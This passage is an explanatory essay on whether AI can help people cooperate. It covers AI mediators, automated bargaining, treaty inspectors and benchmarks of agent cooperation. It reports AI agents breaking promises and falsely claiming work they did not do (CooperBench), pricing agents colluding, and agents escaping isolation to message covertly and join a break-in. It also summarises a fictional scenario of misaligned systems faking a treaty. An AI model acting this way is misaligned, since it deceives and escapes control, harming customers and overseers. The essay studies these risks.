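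People may also trust such a system for bad reasons, or refuse to use it. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggested that participants liked the Habermas Machine partly because they thought it objective, although its designers chose how to train it and how to count the rankings. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) found in a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans that people were less willing to join a discussion if an AI would help run it, and expected the discussion to be worse. Those who saw AI as risky were especially reluctant, so AI mediation might leave out the people whose consent to advanced AI is hardest to win.

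### Cheaper bargaining

People still have to read and reply, however fast a mediator works. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore explores AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Such representatives could also bargain for them.

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people could settle many conflicts by bargaining if bargaining cost nothing. Suppose a nightclub would earn £500 more by staying open late, and 200 neighbours would each lose £2 worth of sleep. The club could pay each neighbour £2, or £400 in total, and keep £100. But if each negotiation costs £1 in time, the 200 negotiations cost £200, which is more than the £100 gain, so there is no deal. If AI agents could handle each negotiation for a penny, the total cost would be £2. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, proposed in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that agents could make deals like this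 routine.

There is some evidence that AI can help people find good trades. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller in a quarrel over a basketball jersey, while an AI played the buyer. The two sides disagreed about a refund, two hostile reviews and who should apologise. If the buyer cares most about the refund and the seller about the bad review, each can give the other what matters most to them. A mediator based on GPT-5 reduced negative emotion more than amateur human mediators did, and suggested more such trades. It may also have led the two sides to better deals when there was more to gain, but that result was only marginally significant.

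The mediators in this experiment could see how much each side valued each issue, which real negotiators usually hide. Hiding it can prevent a deal even when negotiating is easy. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller both keep their valuations secret, and it isn't certain that a trade would benefit both, no voluntary scheme can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. In the nightclub example, if every neighbour had a veto, each could pretend to be a light sleeper and demand £50. An AI agent might help if both sides trusted it enough to tell it their true valuations in confidence, but an agent that served only its owner would have a strong incentive to bluff.

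Even easy bargaining depends on someone having already decided who owns what. If a club has a legal right to make noise, its neighbours must pay for quiet, and poor neighbours may have to go without. Similarly, a migrant who earned far more by moving could offer part of the gain to the people of the new country. The law and many citizens' belief that membership of their country should not be for sale are bigger obstacles to this than the difficulty of negotiating. Refugees often have nothing to offer, so easier bargaining would help them least.

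### Inspectors and advisers

AI might be more useful for checking agreements than for negotiating them. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspectors learn too much. A human inspector cannot forget what she has seen, but an AI inspector could in principle examine every military site, report only whether the country had kept the agreement, and then be erased.

For this to work, both governments would have to be sure that the inspector was honest, had no hidden way of sending secrets home, and really was erased. They would also need secure hardware to run it on, which raises the same problems as verifying what AI chips are doing. Neither would trust an inspector that the other had built alone, so they would have to build it together or each check every part of it.

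In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* (2025), American and Chinese AI systems recommend that both governments replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which will keep the peace between the two countries. In the scenario's darker ending, both original systems are misaligned, the peace treaty is a sham, and the successor eventually kills nearly everyone. The scenario is fiction, but an enforcer strong enough to hold two superpowers to a treaty would also be strong enough to ignore them both. Governments could therefore safely appoint one only after solving alignment.

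Using AI for advice is more modest and requires less trust. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast events such as prices and political outcomes. Those who could consult a language model were roughly a quarter more accurate. Even a model told to be overconfident helped, so people may have benefited partly from having to discuss their reasoning.

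Better forecasts could prevent some conflicts, because a forecaster that both sides trusted could correct the kind of overconfidence that ruled out a settlement in Goldstein's example. Forecasts that narrowed down where AI becomes dangerous might help even more, since Barrett and Dannenberg's groups nearly always avoided disaster when they knew the threshold. But accurate information can also do harm, as when a team in an AI race learns that a rival is close behind.

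### Do AI systems cooperate with one another?

AI agents that bargain and keep agreements for people will have to cooperate with other agents. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out a research programme on this. It points out that some of the most celebrated AI systems had mastered games such as chess and Go, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, whereas most human dealings mix shared and conflicting interests. It calls for research on four things that cooperation requires: understanding what others want and will do, communicating with them, making commitments that others can believe, and setting up institutions such as rules and systems for tracking reputations.

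Recent tests suggest that AI systems have not acquired these abilities just by becoming more capable. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gave pairs of AI agents 652 programming tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same software. The features were compatible but usually required changes to overlapping code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the success rate of a single agent adding both features. The gap was similar for MiniMax-M2 and narrower for two smaller Qwen models, which did badly even alone.

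On a set of 46 tasks, the success rate fell as teams grew, from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Messaging each other helped agents avoid editing the same lines but did not make them significantly more likely to succeed, because they could agree on where each would work and still write incompatible code.

Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent had heard its partner's plan but carried on as if the partner would not follow it. In 32%, an agent broke a promise. One said it would add a check to a particular part of the program and later reported doing so, but the check was missing. Its partner could not see the first agent's copy of the code and had to trust the claim. The remaining failures came from poor communication, such as unanswered questions. Pairs did better when they made specific promises, down to the line numbers,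 and when one agent proposed a plan in its first message.

Companies have since replaced these models with much stronger ones, but their coordination still seems to lag behind their other abilities. In October, *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) judged that current AI models remain fairly poor at it. The paper cites OpenAI's Noam Brown, who attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents. Brown and his colleagues have found that agents trained together easily fall into the habit of working separately.

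CooperBench measures whether agents with the same goal can work together. Shared-resource games also test whether they will hold back when they could gain by taking more. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues had groups of five AI agents fish from a simulated lake. The lake held up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever the agents left doubled each month up to that limit. If each agent caught no more than ten tons a month, the fish would last indefinitely. Most of the 15 models tested fished the lake empty, and even the best kept the fish from running out in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

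Better reasoning does not reliably make AI models more cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had language models play a public goods game with optional punishment, much like Fehr and Gächter's. Some ordinary models cooperated well, but OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, often chose to free ride. A model that reasons carefully about its own payoff may be quicker to work out that free riding increases it. The models tested are now old, so the results are a reason for caution about this way of improving AI, but they don't show how today's systems behave.

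### Would superintelligence be cooperative?

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that making AI more capable will not by itself make it cooperative. They call the usual approach to building AI "solipsistic" because developers train and test systems as if the rest of the world would not react to them. A test question stays the same however often a model answers it, but people, institutions and other AI systems change their behaviour once a model is in use.

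The harder an AI exploits a pattern in its data, the faster others adapt and destroy the pattern. One illustration uses restaurants in San Francisco. Rival booking agents learn to make fake reservations so that their own users always get a table. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and pricing software raises prices because demand looks high. Each system works as intended, yet hundreds of people go without dinner while tables sit empty.

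Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a superintelligent system could predict how others would react, because its arrival would create situations with no precedent to learn from, and people would change their behaviour again once they knew what it had predicted. Even perfect predictions would not give it the right to decide for everyone, because whether people accept a decision depends partly on whether they could challenge it.

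Their reply shows that a superintelligence would sometimes be surprised, but people cooperate without foreseeing everything. They try something, see how others respond and adjust. An AI that kept learning after its release could do the same, and might learn much faster. This seems the best objection to their thesis. They could answer that by the time the AI adjusted, society might be stuck in a bad arrangement, as when everyone depends on a system that nobody would choose again. The strength of that answer depends on how quickly mistakes become permanent.

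Trivedi and colleagues also argue that competition for customers, who could abandon AI agents that cheat, rewards cooperation only under certain conditions, such as repeated dealings between partners who can recognise each other. An AI agent's owner can make it harder to recognise by retraining it or operating through another company. Customers may also want an agent that cooperates with the wrong people. A hotel owner, for example, would welcome pricing software that never started a price war with other hotels, even though guests would pay more.

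### When cooperation does harm

Economists have already seen pricing software collude in simulations. Trivedi and colleagues cite several experiments in which AI agents, including some based on language models, learned to keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement, or divided a market between them. In game-theoretic terms, the sellers have escaped a prisoner's dilemma, but their customers pay higher prices. Dafoe and colleagues had warned that skill at cooperating would also make it easier to collude and to exclude outsiders.

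Agents can also collude against the people in charge of them. Imas and colleagues describe the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared storage area and used it as a message board, exchanging some 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then took part in the break-in. Their teamwork was flawed, because they held false beliefs about how OpenAI was grading them, but it was enough to do damage. Companies that use some AI systems to monitor others are relying on the monitors not to cooperate with the systems they monitor.

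Better coordination among AI systems could also concentrate economic power. In an example from Imas and colleagues, the most productive size for a firm is

*m* = 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1,

where *c* measures how well its members coordinate. With *c* at 0.75, the best size is 6. It rises to 34 at 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. If *c* exceeds 1, output per member keeps rising with size, and a single giant AI firm can take over a large enough market. Imas and colleagues stress that this is not a forecast. Still, it means that research to make AI agents better partners for one another could leave people with less to bargain with.

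Persuasion is a danger even when AI systems deal only with people. *LLMs are ideological chameleons* cites evidence that AI-written messages can change political attitudes about as much as arguments written by people. A government or party could use AI to hold a separate conversation with every voter, which no campaign could afford to do with human staff. In an experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased. Suspicion therefore offers some protection, but an AI mediator with a reputation for neutrality would be especially useful to anyone who could secretly influence it.

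Unbreakable commitments may be the most lasting danger. In 1825, France sent warships to Haiti and made it promise 150 million francs to compensate former colonists, including for the people they had enslaved. Haiti could not pay, and in 1838 France reduced the total to 90 million. A perfect enforcer would have held Haiti to the original sum. If AI made promises fully believable, it would do the same for the threats that worry MacAskill and Moorhouse. Agreements could include a right to renegotiate, but a stronger party could use that right to escape its obligations, which is the commitment problem the enforcer was supposed to solve.

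### Will the help arrive in time?

The AI tools that people could use soonest would have the smallest effect on cooperation. AI mediators and forecasting assistants already exist, and diplomats could try them on minor disputes, where a mistake would do little harm. An AI that could police a treaty between superpowers would have to be highly capable and reliably aligned. By the time anyone could build one, governments would already have made the hardest decisions about whether to slow AI development and how much risk to accept.

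Trust in AI may take longer to develop than the technology. A forecaster earns trust through years of accurate predictions, and a mediator earns it by settling disputes in ways both sides later consider fair. Chinese and American officials have little reason to confide in systems built by companies in each other's countries. If Amodei was right about how soon a swarm of agents could become dangerous, there is almost no time to build such a record. Slowing AI development would provide more time, but rivals would have to agree to slow down without most of the help that AI might one day give them.
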